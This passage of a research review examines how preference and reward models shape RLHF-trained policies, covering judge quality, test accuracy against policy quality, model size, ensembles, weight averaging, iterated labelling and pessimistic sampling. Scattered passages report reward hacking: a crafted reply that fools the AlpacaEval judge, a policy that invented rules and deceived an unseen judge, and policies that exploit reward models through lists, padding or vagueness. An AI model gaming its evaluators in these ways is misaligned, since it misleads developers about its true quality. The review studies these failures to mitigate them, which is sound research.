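By the third round, the open judges had produced 62% of the gain from GPT-4o for Llama and 82% for Mistral. Llama's results with the two judges differed by less than 2 points after each of the first two rounds and by 5 points after the third. A better judge may therefore matter more as the policy improves. Mistral's whole gain with the open judge came in the first round, when its average answer length rose from 1,375 to 8,264 characters. Mistral Large 2 formatted its scores less consistently than the other judges.

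The share of the gain depends on which model the policies are compared with. Against answers from an older version of GPT-4, training with the open judge gave Llama only 45% of the gain from training with GPT-4o, but gave Mistral slightly more than GPT-4o did. In raw win rate against GPT-4o, the two Llama policies were almost level, at 47.5% and 48.3%.

These runs provide little evidence about small preference models, since every judge had at least 70 billion parameters or was a leading proprietary model. Much of the improvement also came from the teacher's answers. In a separate set of runs with the Llama policy, leaving them out reduced the final win rate from 43.9% to 37.0%, which removed more than half of the gain over the starting policy. Tsai and colleagues did not record which model wrote the teacher's answers in the runs with open judges. If the open judge wrote them, weaker teacher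 answers could explain part of the gap.

Other choices in the procedure mattered at least as much as the judge. Each round normally reuses some pairs from earlier rounds, and leaving these out lowered the win rate by about 10 points in a matched comparison. Two learning rates gave raw win rates 5 to 10 points apart. Tsai and colleagues also tried SPPO on the same Llama policy, tuning only the learning rate, and the policy finished slightly below its starting point. They draw no conclusion about SPPO from this, but it shows how easily the set-up can hide a preference model's contribution.

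### What these win rates can show

Most of the differences between preference models in these experiments are 5 points or less, and chance can explain a good part of that. Tsai and colleagues put the standard error of a raw AlpacaEval win rate at up to 1.9 points, which implies a standard error of about 2.7 points for the difference between two independent evaluations. Comparing two policies on the same instructions reduces this error but does not remove the variation between training runs. Tang's repeat of SPPO scored 1.6 points above Wu's after the first round and 0.6 points above it after the third. Tsai and colleagues ran full DNO on the Llama policy in two configurations, which scored 45.3% and 43.9% with average answer lengths of 3,786 and 5,324 characters. A third version, with its own training code and a limit on the number of steps, scored 37.7%.

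The AlpacaEval judge can also be fooled. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment by Zheng and colleagues (2025), who wrote a single reply designed to manipulate the judge and submitted it for every instruction. The reply answered none of the instructions but achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%, far above any policy trained with PairRM. Ordinary training is unlikely to find that exact reply, and a policy trained against PairRM receives no feedback from the AlpacaEval judge. But in the experiments with reasoning judges, the policy that learned to invent rules also deceived a judge it had never trained against. A high AlpacaEval win rate therefore needs support from a different kind of test, such as MT-Bench or GSM8K, where the gains from SPPO were small or absent.

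Another problem is preference leakage, in which a judge favours models trained on data from a model related to the judge. According to Tsai and colleagues, Li and colleagues (2026) found that this bias averaged about 24% on their measure when the judge and the data generator were the same model, and between 3% and 9% when the two belonged to the same family.

DNO is much more exposed to this than SPPO with PairRM. In the main DNO runs, GPT-4o wrote the teacher's answers, scored the candidates, provided the opponent's answers and judged the final comparison. Part of the 5-point advantage over the 70-billion-parameter Llama judge could therefore come from GPT-4o favouring answers that resemble its own. If so, the Llama judge kept more than 62% of the real improvement.

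## Studies of whether test accuracy predicts the quality of the trained model

Training a policy against every candidate preference model would take too much compute, so developers usually compare the candidates on test sets. Larger models tend to score higher, but if higher scores don't lead to better policies, this is not a reason to use them.

### How test scores change with size

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The answer with more net votes counted as the preferred one. They measured the Bradley–Terry loss on 12 test sets of three kinds throughout training.

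In the adversarial tests, the worse answer is well written but is off topic or contains a planted error. Losses on these tests fell steadily with more training data at every model size. The objective tests have correct answers, in subjects such as mathematics and code. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did not generalise to any of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on some and got worse on harder ones, while the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six. The subjective tests use the preferences of people or GPT-4. On these tests, losses soon stopped falling or rose, and the two larger models scored about the same.

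Wang and colleagues attribute part of this last result to style. With more parameters and more data, their models relied less on length and formatting, which Chatbot Arena voters and GPT-4 tend to reward. After a statistical correction for style, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one, except on GPT-4's preferences. So a larger preference model can look no better on a subjective test because it shares fewer of the labellers' biases. More training data still did not help after the correction, and style does not explain why.

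The researchers also fine-tuned ordinary 7- and 72-billion-parameter language models on three existing preference datasets, without the StackExchange data. The table gives style-corrected accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes and on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge.

| Preference data | Pairs | Votes, 7 billion | Votes, 72 billion | Knowledge, 7 billion | Knowledge, 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
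| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 63.3% | 64.8% | 63.6% | 70.2% |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 63.2% | 65.1% | 65.6% | 72.4% |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 66.2% | 68.1% | 68.0% | 79.0% |

The large model, with ten times as many parameters, was at most 2 points better than the small one at predicting people's votes, and the small model trained on the largest dataset beat the large model trained on either of the other two. On knowledge questions, the large model scored 7 to 11 points higher, and the small model did not match it with any dataset. Better preference data can make up for a small model's weakness in predicting votes, but pretraining probably supplies most of the knowledge.

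### A small model with better data

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 26 million pairs selected from a pool of 40 million. People checked a small part of the pool, using search engines and other tools. Guided by these checked examples, language models labelled more pairs, and the researchers used the resulting reward models to filter the rest. Adding 12 million pairs without filtering brought no improvement over the first small dataset.

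Their 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 75.2 over seven test sets, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model, a 70-billion-parameter model. The larger model still scored higher on RewardBench and RewardBench 2. With the same data, the average within the Qwen3 family rose from 70.9 at 0.6 billion parameters to 79.3 at 8 billion. But an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama reached 85.8, so the starting model mattered nearly as much as a large increase in size.

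Liu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train two policies with two of the new reward models and two of their earlier ones. The last two columns give each policy's average score on four chat benchmarks.

| Reward model | Size | Test average | Llama policy, 8 billion | Qwen policy, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Earlier, built on Llama | 8 billion | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
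| Earlier, built on Gemma | 27 billion | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| New, built on Qwen3 | 4 billion | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| New, built on Llama | 8 billion | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

Both policies did better on the chat benchmarks when their reward model had a higher test average, and the 4-billion-parameter reward model trained on better data outperformed the earlier 27-billion-parameter one. However, language models judge these benchmarks, so the results may partly reflect preferences that the judges share with the language models that labelled the new data.

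### Four larger comparisons

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used nine public reward models of 7 to 340 billion parameters to train nine copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy. For each of 8,000 prompts, a reward model scored 16 answers from the starting policy, and DPO then trained the policy to prefer the highest-scoring answer to a randomly chosen one. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 votes comparing the policies.

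Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models of 8 billion parameters and varied their quality by reversing different shares of the training labels. Each one took a turn as the gold model while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the policy achieved:

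(J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀)).

J is the average gold score, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy optimised against the proxy, and π* is the policy optimised against the gold model.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 public reward models on mathematics problems, where quality was measured by whether the answer was correct. The largest comparison is in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from an 8-billion-parameter policy, and 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO.

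| Study | Reward models | Method | Correlation between test accuracy and result | What predicted the result better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | 0.77 | Accuracy on the weakest categories of prompt (0.80) |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-n | 0.75 | Ranking five answers per prompt instead of two |
| | | PPO | 0.64 | The same |
| Kim and colleagues | 14 | Best-of-n, PPO | Weak for existing mathematics tests | Comparing right answers with several wrong ones from different models |
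| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-n | 0.87 | – |
| | 17 | PPO | Weak above a modest score | Whether policy and reward model had the same lineage |

The correlation of 0.77 comes from only nine reward models, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many combinations of metrics and prompt categories, and the highest of many noisy correlations is likely to overstate the true one. Across the same nine policies, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with users' votes.

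### Why accuracy predicts best-of-n better than PPO

If a preference model's errors are normal and independent of quality, accuracy determines how much of the proxy gain is real. Wen and colleagues calculated this relationship numerically, but it also has a simple form:

real share of the gain = cos²(π · (1 − accuracy)),

where π is the number 3.14…. A reward model that ranks 75% of random pairs correctly turns half of its proxy gain into true gain. At 90% accuracy, the share is also about 90%.

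Wen's best-of-n results did not all follow this curve. With one gold model, true quality hardly fell as n increased. With another, it fell for nearly every proxy, although some were about as accurate as those used with the first. Independent noise never makes quality fall, so those proxies must have had other errors that their accuracy did not reflect.

Errors in the preference model affect PPO more than best-of-n because PPO changes the policy and so produces answers unlike those in the test set. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with the best-of-n result on those prompts, but only 0.15 with the PPO result. The test pairs that best predicted the PPO result compared a top-ranked answer with a middling one, while those that best predicted the best-of-n result compared a middling answer with a poor one. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO pushes the policy towards answers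 near the top of the ranking, so errors in judging those answers do more damage.

An accurate reward model can also make PPO training slow if its reward variance is low. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) adds that accuracy counts every error against a reward model, although different errors affect training differently.

In the PPO runs by Malik and colleagues, accuracy separated poor reward models from adequate ones but did little to predict differences among the adequate ones. The starting policy averaged 54.1 over nine benchmarks, and suitable reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies at around 60. The researchers reported the best checkpoint from runs with several settings, so their results do not show when policy quality began to decline, and a reward model that failed early could look as good as one that failed late.

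Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy, Tulu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI had trained from the base version of Llama 3.1. Reward models that started from Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 gave much worse PPO results than those that started from Tulu, although both lines came from the same base model. Results were also worse when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself. A developer who replaces a small reward model with a larger one of a different lineage may get a worse policy, because the mismatch can outweigh the benefit of the extra size.

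### Building a test that predicts better

Kim and colleagues looked for a test that would predict over-optimisation directly. For each reward model, they fitted Gao's best-of-n formula to two curves, the proxy score and the true score, and calculated

γ = (area between the two curves) / (area under the true curve).

If the curves coincide, γ is 0. γ reflects ordinary noise as well as over-optimisation. If the true score rises steadily at half the rate of the proxy score, γ is 1, although quality never falls.

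A lower γ was associated with better policies, and γ explained more than 70% of the variation in PPO results. But measuring γ requires scoring 1,024 answers to each of 500 problems, or about half a million scores per reward model. The researchers therefore checked how well each of 16 tests that need less computation predicted γ for two policies, a model specialised for mathematics and a general chat model.

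The mathematics test in RewardBench pairs a correct solution written by a person with an incorrect one from a version of GPT-4 without RLHF. Accuracy on this test explained only 3% of the variation in γ for the specialist policy. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could often tell them apart without checking the mathematics. When both solutions were machine-written and the wrong one came from a randomly chosen model, accuracy explained 82% of the variation. Comparing one correct solution with nine wrong ones from different models raised this to 94%.

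However, the tests that best predicted γ were not the best at predicting PPO results. One explained close to 90% of the variation in γ but 74% of the variation in PPO results, where another explained more than 83%. Kim and colleagues warn against designing a benchmark only to match γ, because Goodhart's law applies to γ as well.

The test by Frick and colleagues better predicted the quality of the trained model when they gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories of prompt. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area during training, so strength elsewhere does not make up for it. An average score can hide such a weakness.

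### What the human votes show about size

Frick and colleagues tested nine reward models, including three pairs in which both models came from the same developer. The scores below come from Chatbot Arena votes on the trained policies and use the Elo scale, on which the untrained policy scored 1,178.

| Reward models | Smaller model | Larger model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene, 8 and 70 billion | 1,209 | 1,216 | +7 |
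| InternLM2, 7 and 20 billion | 1,204 | 1,173 | −31 |
| Skywork, 8 and 27 billion | 1,176 | 1,173 | −3 |

Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so only the difference between the two InternLM2 models is clear. The policy trained with the smaller model scored 31 points higher, which means it wins 54% of comparisons, although the larger model was more accurate on questions with correct answers (63% against 60%). The largest reward model, Nvidia's Nemotron with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring policy, at 1,172.

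These results come from a single round of offline DPO on the starting policy's own answers. Frick and colleagues note that PPO may be more prone to over-optimisation and need different qualities in a reward model. In Gao's experiments, larger proxies helped most after the policy had moved far from its starting point, an effect this set-up does not test.

### The accuracy paradox

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. They used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older language model, to answer ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models assessed relevance, factuality and completeness, and for each of these qualities the best policy came from a reward model of intermediate accuracy.

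All the reward models were versions of one network, Longformer-base, trained for different numbers of steps. The most accurate models scored the trained policies.

| Quality | Training steps | Accuracy of the reward models | Accuracy of the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2 to 2,852 | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 2 to 1,256 | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 30 to 5,730 | 44–70% | 70.9% |

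Chen and colleagues' experiment compares shorter with longer training of the same network. They acknowledge as a limitation that they did not test reward models of different sizes or architectures. Longer training can make a reward model overfit or change the spread of its scores without changing what it can represent. They attribute the paradox to overfitting, which does not imply that a larger network would have the same problem.

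The graders were also hardly more accurate than the best reward models being tested. A grader that misjudges three pairs in ten can easily rank two similar policies in the wrong order, and picking the winner from many runs makes this problem worse. If ten reward models produced equally good policies, noise would put the most accurate model's policy first only one time in ten. Chen and colleagues also stopped each run when its KL divergence passed a threshold, so some policies may have had more training than others.

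The paradox could still be real in this setting. On relevance, the reward model that produced the best policy gave more varied scores than the most accurate one, which fits the theory of reward variance. On factuality, however, the reward model that produced the best policy gave less varied scores than the most accurate one, so variance can't explain all three results. The study is a reason not to choose a reward model by accuracy alone, but it provides very little evidence against large reward models.

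### From accuracy to capacity

It is tempting to reason that size raises accuracy, accuracy predicts better policies, and size must therefore improve policies. Correlations do not combine in this way. If size correlates with accuracy at a, and accuracy correlates with policy quality at b, the correlation between size and policy quality can be anything from

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) to ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

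With a = 0.5 and b = 0.77, the correlation between size and policy quality can be anywhere from −0.17 to 0.94. It must be positive only if a² + b² exceeds 1. Among the nine reward models of Frick and colleagues, the correlation between the logarithm of size and the Arena score is about −0.3, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample this small.

Most of these reward models differ in starting model and training data as well as size, so a correlation across them can't separate the effects. The ten models of Wen and colleagues avoid this problem, but they are all the same size. Their result shows how label noise affects a policy through accuracy, but a larger model might gain the same accuracy by making different errors. In one experiment, reasoning judges trained worse policies than answer-only judges despite testing better.

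A larger reward model's average score can also understate its advantage in some categories. Malik and colleagues released reward models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, both built on Llama 3.1, that scored 72.8 and 76.1 on RewardBench 2. The larger model was 7 points ahead on factuality, 8 on mathematics and 12 on questions with several right answers, but slightly behind on safety, staying on topic and following precise instructions. Factuality scores best predicted best-of-n results across the 113 reward models, so the larger model may be more useful for picking answers than its 3-point lead suggests.

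None of the four comparisons here was designed to test whether a preference model's capacity matters beyond its accuracy. Researchers would need a large and a small preference model that were equally accurate on the policy's own answers, and would have to train the same policy against each until quality fell. Gao and colleagues suspected that two such models would withstand optimisation equally well, but their evidence was weak and came from best-of-n sampling.

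## Experiments on alternatives to a larger preference model

A larger preference model usually has to start from a larger pretrained model, which is expensive to train. Developers can instead combine several small preference models, collect new labels as the policy changes, penalise answers that the preference model may be scoring wrongly, or add rewards that a program can check. These remedies are most useful if they raise the peak in true quality or delay the downturn. If they only keep the policy from reaching the downturn, a KL penalty or early stopping would achieve the same.

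### Scoring with several reward models

An ensemble is a group of k reward models that all score the same answer. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores r₁ to r_k:

mean: (1/k) · Σ rᵢ

minimum: min rᵢ

mean less variance: (1/k) · Σ rᵢ − λ · Var(r₁, …, r_k)

Here λ sets how heavily disagreement between the reward models counts against an answer. Suppose five reward models score a padded answer 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and a good answer 1.6, 1.7, 1.8, 1.9 and 2.0. The padded answer has the higher mean, 2.0 against 1.8, so a policy trained on the mean could still exploit the one faulty model. But the padded answer has the lower minimum, and with λ = 0.5 its mean minus λ times its variance is 0, compared with about 1.8 for the good answer. If all five models scored the padded answer 6, it would rank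 higher under every rule.

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao's experiment with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, and ensembles of five reward models with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters each. The models in each ensemble learned from the same comparisons and differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting weights of the output layer. In some runs the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

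Choosing the best of 12,500 answers with an ensemble of 44-million-parameter preference models raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single member when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. Taking the minimum of the members' scores or penalising their variance prevented any downturn in the gold score, but taking the mean did not when the labels were noisy.

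With PPO, taking the minimum of the ensemble's scores or penalising their variance reduced the decline in gold score but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented the decline without noticeably reducing quality, and the gold score stayed near its peak even when training continued for 10,000 steps. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to do the same, which lowered the final gold score considerably, so the ensemble did more than stop the policy early.

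The benefit did not shrink as the reward models grew. With noisy labels, PPO policies trained with the variance penalty beat those trained on single reward models of the same size in 59% of comparisons at 7 million parameters and 63% at both 44 million and 1.3 billion.

The five 44-million-parameter members had similar losses on held-out comparisons, yet some over-optimised while the one with the highest loss did not. This counts against Gao's suspicion that reward models with equal loss withstand optimisation equally well.

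### Five small models or one larger one

Comparing results across model sizes helps show whether an ensemble is a better use of compute than a single larger model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times on human preferences. This let them build ensembles either from five separately pretrained models or from five fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model. They scored the results with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preferences.

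The table covers ensembles that average the scores of separately pretrained members. The best-of-n rows give win rates over the starting policy, and the reinforcement-learning rows give the best average score among the KL penalties tested.

| Test | One 220M | Five 220M | One 770M | Five 770M | One 3B | Five 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best of 64 | 68.5% | 72.1% | 79.2% | 85.0% | 85.3% | 90.0% |
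| Chat, best of 32 | 72.7% | 75.2% | 75.9% | 79.2% | 77.9% | 81.6% |
| Summaries, reinforcement learning | −0.40 | −0.34 | 1.51 | 2.04 | 1.73 | 2.37 |
| Chat, reinforcement learning | 1.43 | 1.75 | 1.83 | 2.29 | 2.32 | 2.65 |

An ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models has 3.9 billion parameters in total, so it takes somewhat more compute to run than one 3-billion-parameter model. It did about as well as the larger model on two of the four tests and better on the other two. An ensemble of five 220-million-parameter models has 1.1 billion parameters in total but did worse than one 770-million-parameter model on every test, by a wide margin on summaries. An ensemble can therefore substitute for some increase in model size, but not if its members are too weak.

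Pretraining each ensemble member separately also takes a lot of compute, which is easy to overlook. A developer can often download a pretrained model of the next size up, but rarely five independently pretrained models of the same size. An ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model avoids this problem, but it scored below the single 3-billion-parameter model on all four tests, by a small margin on three of them.

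The chat runs also show when the downturn began. In the next table, the KL penalty weakens from left to right, which lets the policy move further from its starting point.

| Reward models | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 220M | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 | – |
| Five 220M | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 | – |
| One 770M | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.51 | – |
| Five 770M | 1.50 | 2.10 | 2.29 | – |
| One 3B | 1.59 | 2.02 | 2.32 | 2.25 |
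| Five 3B | 1.72 | 2.20 | 2.55 | 2.65 |

At every size, using five preference models instead of one raised the peak and moved it to a weaker penalty. Going up one model size had much the same effect.

The model that scored these runs was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on that data, to judge the runs with 3-billion-parameter reward models. Its judgements also favoured the ensembles, but they showed more cases in which further optimisation made the answers worse.

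### Why members make the same mistakes

Averaging removes errors only to the extent that they differ between members. If each member's error has variance σ² and any two members' errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

Averaging the scores of five preference models with independent errors reduces the error variance to a fifth of a single model's. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.5, the variance falls only to 60%, and adding more models can't bring it below half.

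Ensemble members that share a pretrained base make more of the same errors. A limited set of comparisons doesn't determine how a reward model should score unusual answers, so its scores depend partly on what it learned in pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues had a 3-billion-parameter reward model choose the best of 64 summaries. It gave its choices an average score of 2.88, while reward models with the same base gave them 2.63 and those with a different base gave them 2.35. Two reward models with the same base chose the same summary 43% of the time, compared with 26% for two with different bases, and using larger models did not close the gap.

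Even separately pretrained members shared some errors. About 8% of the answers in the chat preference data were lists, but policies trained with the ensemble, or with any of three of its five members, wrote lists roughly half the time. Policies trained to summarise wrote summaries twice as long and copied more from the original text. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary has fewer details to get wrong.

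Disagreement between ensemble members is a useful warning of errors on answers similar to those in the training data. On very different answers, all the members can make the same error, and the variance penalty then has no effect. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, as the ensemble grows, the policy approaches the one that is optimal for the members' average reward. If the members' errors average out to zero, this policy is also optimal for true quality, but if they share a bias, the policy learns it too.

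### Averaging weights instead of scores

An ensemble of five reward models scores every answer five times. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a design that needs less computation, a single 1.3-billion-parameter reward model with three output layers. With a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, this design reduced the over-optimisation seen with ordinary PPO. However, the three outputs rely on the same internal features, so they probably share more errors than separate models would.

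Another option is to average the models themselves. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models with different settings and data orders, then averaged their weights into one model. Reward models that start from the same pretrained weights stay similar enough that the averaged model is at least as accurate as its members are on average, whereas averaging usually fails for networks trained from scratch. Training takes more compute than for a single model, but scoring an answer takes the same amount.

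Weight averaging is also more robust to wrong labels than ensembling. When Ramé and colleagues reversed 25% of the training labels, the averaged model memorised fewer of them than an ensemble did and was more accurate on new kinds of summaries. They explain this with a simplified network in which each training run learns a feature with probability p. The feature then has weight p in an ensemble's average score but p² in the weight-averaged model. In the ensemble, a feature that 90% of runs learn therefore counts three times as much as one that 30% learn. In the averaged model it counts nine times as much, so quirks of individual runs have less effect.

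In reinforcement learning for summarisation, averaging the weights of more reward models raised the peak and delayed the collapse, although going from six models to ten only delayed the collapse. Ramé and colleagues suspect the peak did not rise because the four extra models were less accurate. A policy trained with weight-averaged reward models beat one trained with a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons judged by the language model that had labelled the training data.

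These experiments used one size of reward model, so they don't show how many fine-tuning runs it would take to match a larger model. The method also requires a shared pretrained base, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models have more errors in common when they share one. Averaging can remove errors that vary between fine-tuning runs, but not those that come from the base.

### New labels after each round of training

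Another approach is to label the current policy's answers and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues predicted the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose the policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Each round then adds

(d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)),

and all k rounds together add

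d(α − β log d + β log k).

The gain over a single run is βd log k. In the earlier invented example with α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single run peaks at a gold score of 1.4. Four rounds over the same total distance would reach 3.2. If the four rounds went further, the gold score would peak at four times the single run's peak score and four times its distance, because each round could repeat the best possible single run.

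The extra gain from retraining at a given distance is proportional to β, which is smaller for larger reward models. The formula therefore predicts that larger reward models benefit less from retraining, so retraining and size are partial substitutes.

The derivation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round can be added together. Gao and colleagues warn that the formula can hold only up to some maximum k. Otherwise, a developer could raise quality without limit just by making the rounds shorter.

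In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, 70-million-parameter reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each round, the gold model labelled the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. The most successful approach trained each new reward model on all the labels so far and restarted the policy from its original weights.

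This raised the peak gold score and made the downturn much milder. The gold score fell below its starting level beyond about 200 nats in the first round but stayed above it in the fourth. But the improvements shrank after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained.

The formula doesn't predict this levelling off, but the experiment did not meet its assumptions. Restarting the policy means the distances don't add up, and pooling the labels means the reward model improves from round to round. When the policy instead continued from its previous weights, it began each round already over-optimised and did not recover. Its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The formula predicts losses when every round runs far past its peak, so this result doesn't refute it either.

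Some of the improvement came from having more labels, since the last reward model was trained on four times as many as the first. Fresh labels also helped apart from the increase in number, since a reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 still did better than the first. Training on all the labels together worked best. Combining reward models from different rounds, by averaging either their scores or their weights, did no better than using the latest one alone.

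Wolf and colleagues also tried reward models of 160 million parameters, which consistently did better than those of 70 million. The difference was largest when they combined reward models from different rounds, and combining the larger models worked almost as well as pooling the labels. Extra size made combining models more effective in this experiment, but a twofold difference between very small models is weak evidence about larger ones.

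### Pessimism about unfamiliar answers

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y), whereas the chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − 1, with y drawn from π.

The policy in the earlier heavy-tailed example has a KL divergence of only 0.003 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 10 billion, so even a very light chi-squared penalty would rule it out.

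This divergence also limits how far the proxy can overrate a policy. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the proxy's scores on the reference policy's answers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

average proxy score − average true quality ≤ ε · √(1 + χ²).

Subtracting the right-hand side from the proxy score gives an estimate that never exceeds true quality, and pessimistic methods maximise such an estimate. Halving the preference model's error could allow 1 + χ² to be four times as large at the same risk, so a more accurate model is still valuable.

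Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, used the chi-squared penalty in an alternative to best-of-n that leaves the policy's weights unchanged. If the penalty has weight β/2, the best policy is

π(y) = π_ref(y) · max(0, (r(y) − c)/β),

where c makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer's probability rises in a straight line with its score above c, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially. An answer with a large error in its score therefore gains much less. The method draws n answers and accepts or rejects them at random so that the result follows this policy as closely as possible. Once n is large enough for that, drawing more answers does not increase the optimisation any further.

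Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-n eventually gets worse as n grows, while their pessimistic method does not. They confirmed this on GSM8K with a public reward model and several policies. As n increased, accuracy under best-of-n rose and then fell, but under the pessimistic method it levelled off. The pessimistic method also reached a higher peak in some experiments.

A developer who knew the best n could avoid much of the downturn with ordinary best-of-n. The main practical benefit of pessimism is that a poor choice of n does less harm, although the developer has to choose β instead. Huang and colleagues also proved that, for every method of this kind, the worst-case shortfall from a good comparison policy is at least a quarter of ε · √(1 + χ²), where χ² is that policy's divergence from the reference policy. Pessimism can make the best use of an inaccurate preference model, but only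 a smaller ε lowers this minimum shortfall.

The same idea works during training, where the χPO method applies a chi-squared penalty to offline preference learning. Tang's regularised self-play similarly replaces the usual KL penalty with other measures of distance.

### Checkable answers and separate criteria

For some tasks, a developer can check answers directly instead of relying entirely on a preference model. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, combined a generative judge with programs that verify answers to reasoning problems. The programs were the hardest for the policy to exploit, followed by a judge that could see a correct answer. A judge that compared the policy's answer with the best of several from an earlier model was the easiest to exploit. This fits Wang's results on school mathematics,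 where rewarding correct answers improved the policy, although training with any of the judges had produced no detectable improvement.

Shen and colleagues also selected training prompts that were difficult and less open to exploitation, and trained on mathematics and code early in the run. They report substantial overall gains at two model sizes. Their approach is limited because a program cannot check a short story or personal advice.

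For such tasks, a developer can break the judgement into criteria, often called a rubric. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, tested an early version of this idea. A prompted language model scored each answer on 13 features, such as factuality, readability and repetition. They then fitted a weight w_c for each feature c to preference data:

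P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(Σ w_c · (r_c(y₁) − r_c(y₂))).

This method fits only 14 weights to the preference data, including one for answer length, whereas an ordinary reward model fits billions. In a gold-model experiment with best-of-n sampling, the gold score diverged from the proxy score later than it did with an ordinary reward model built on the same 3-billion-parameter language model. With n = 16, answers chosen using the feature scores beat unselected answers 74% of the time on chat prompts, compared with 59% for the ordinary reward model. On a set of forum questions, the figures were 58% and 56%, a difference too small to show which method was better.

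The method restricts what the preference model can learn from labels and relies on pretraining for everything else. Using a more capable language model, GPT-3.5, to score the features still raised the win rates to 81% and 67%. More capacity may therefore help with scoring each feature even where it would be harmful when fitting the preference data.

Liu, Yu and colleagues found that policies over-optimised even against a judge that used criteria written for each instruction.

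### Costs and effects of each remedy

| Remedy | Extra cost | Effect on the peak | Effect on the downturn | More than one preference-model size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with a shared base | Several fine-tuning runs, several scores per answer | Raises it | Delays it; a small KL penalty can prevent it | Yes, 7 million to 3 billion |
| Ensemble with separate pretraining | The same, plus several pretraining runs | Raises it more | Delays it further, but shared errors remain | Yes, 220 million to 3 billion |
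| One model with three output layers | Very small | Unclear | Makes it milder | No, 1.3 billion only |
| Weight averaging | Several fine-tuning runs, one score per answer | Raises it, with no further gain from six to ten models | Delays it | No |
| New labels each round, pooled | Labelling and retraining | Raises it, with smaller gains after three rounds | Makes it much milder | Yes, 70 and 160 million |
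| Pessimistic sampling | Many answers per prompt, one setting to tune | Sometimes raises it | Prevents it as n grows | Several reward models, but no isolated test of size |
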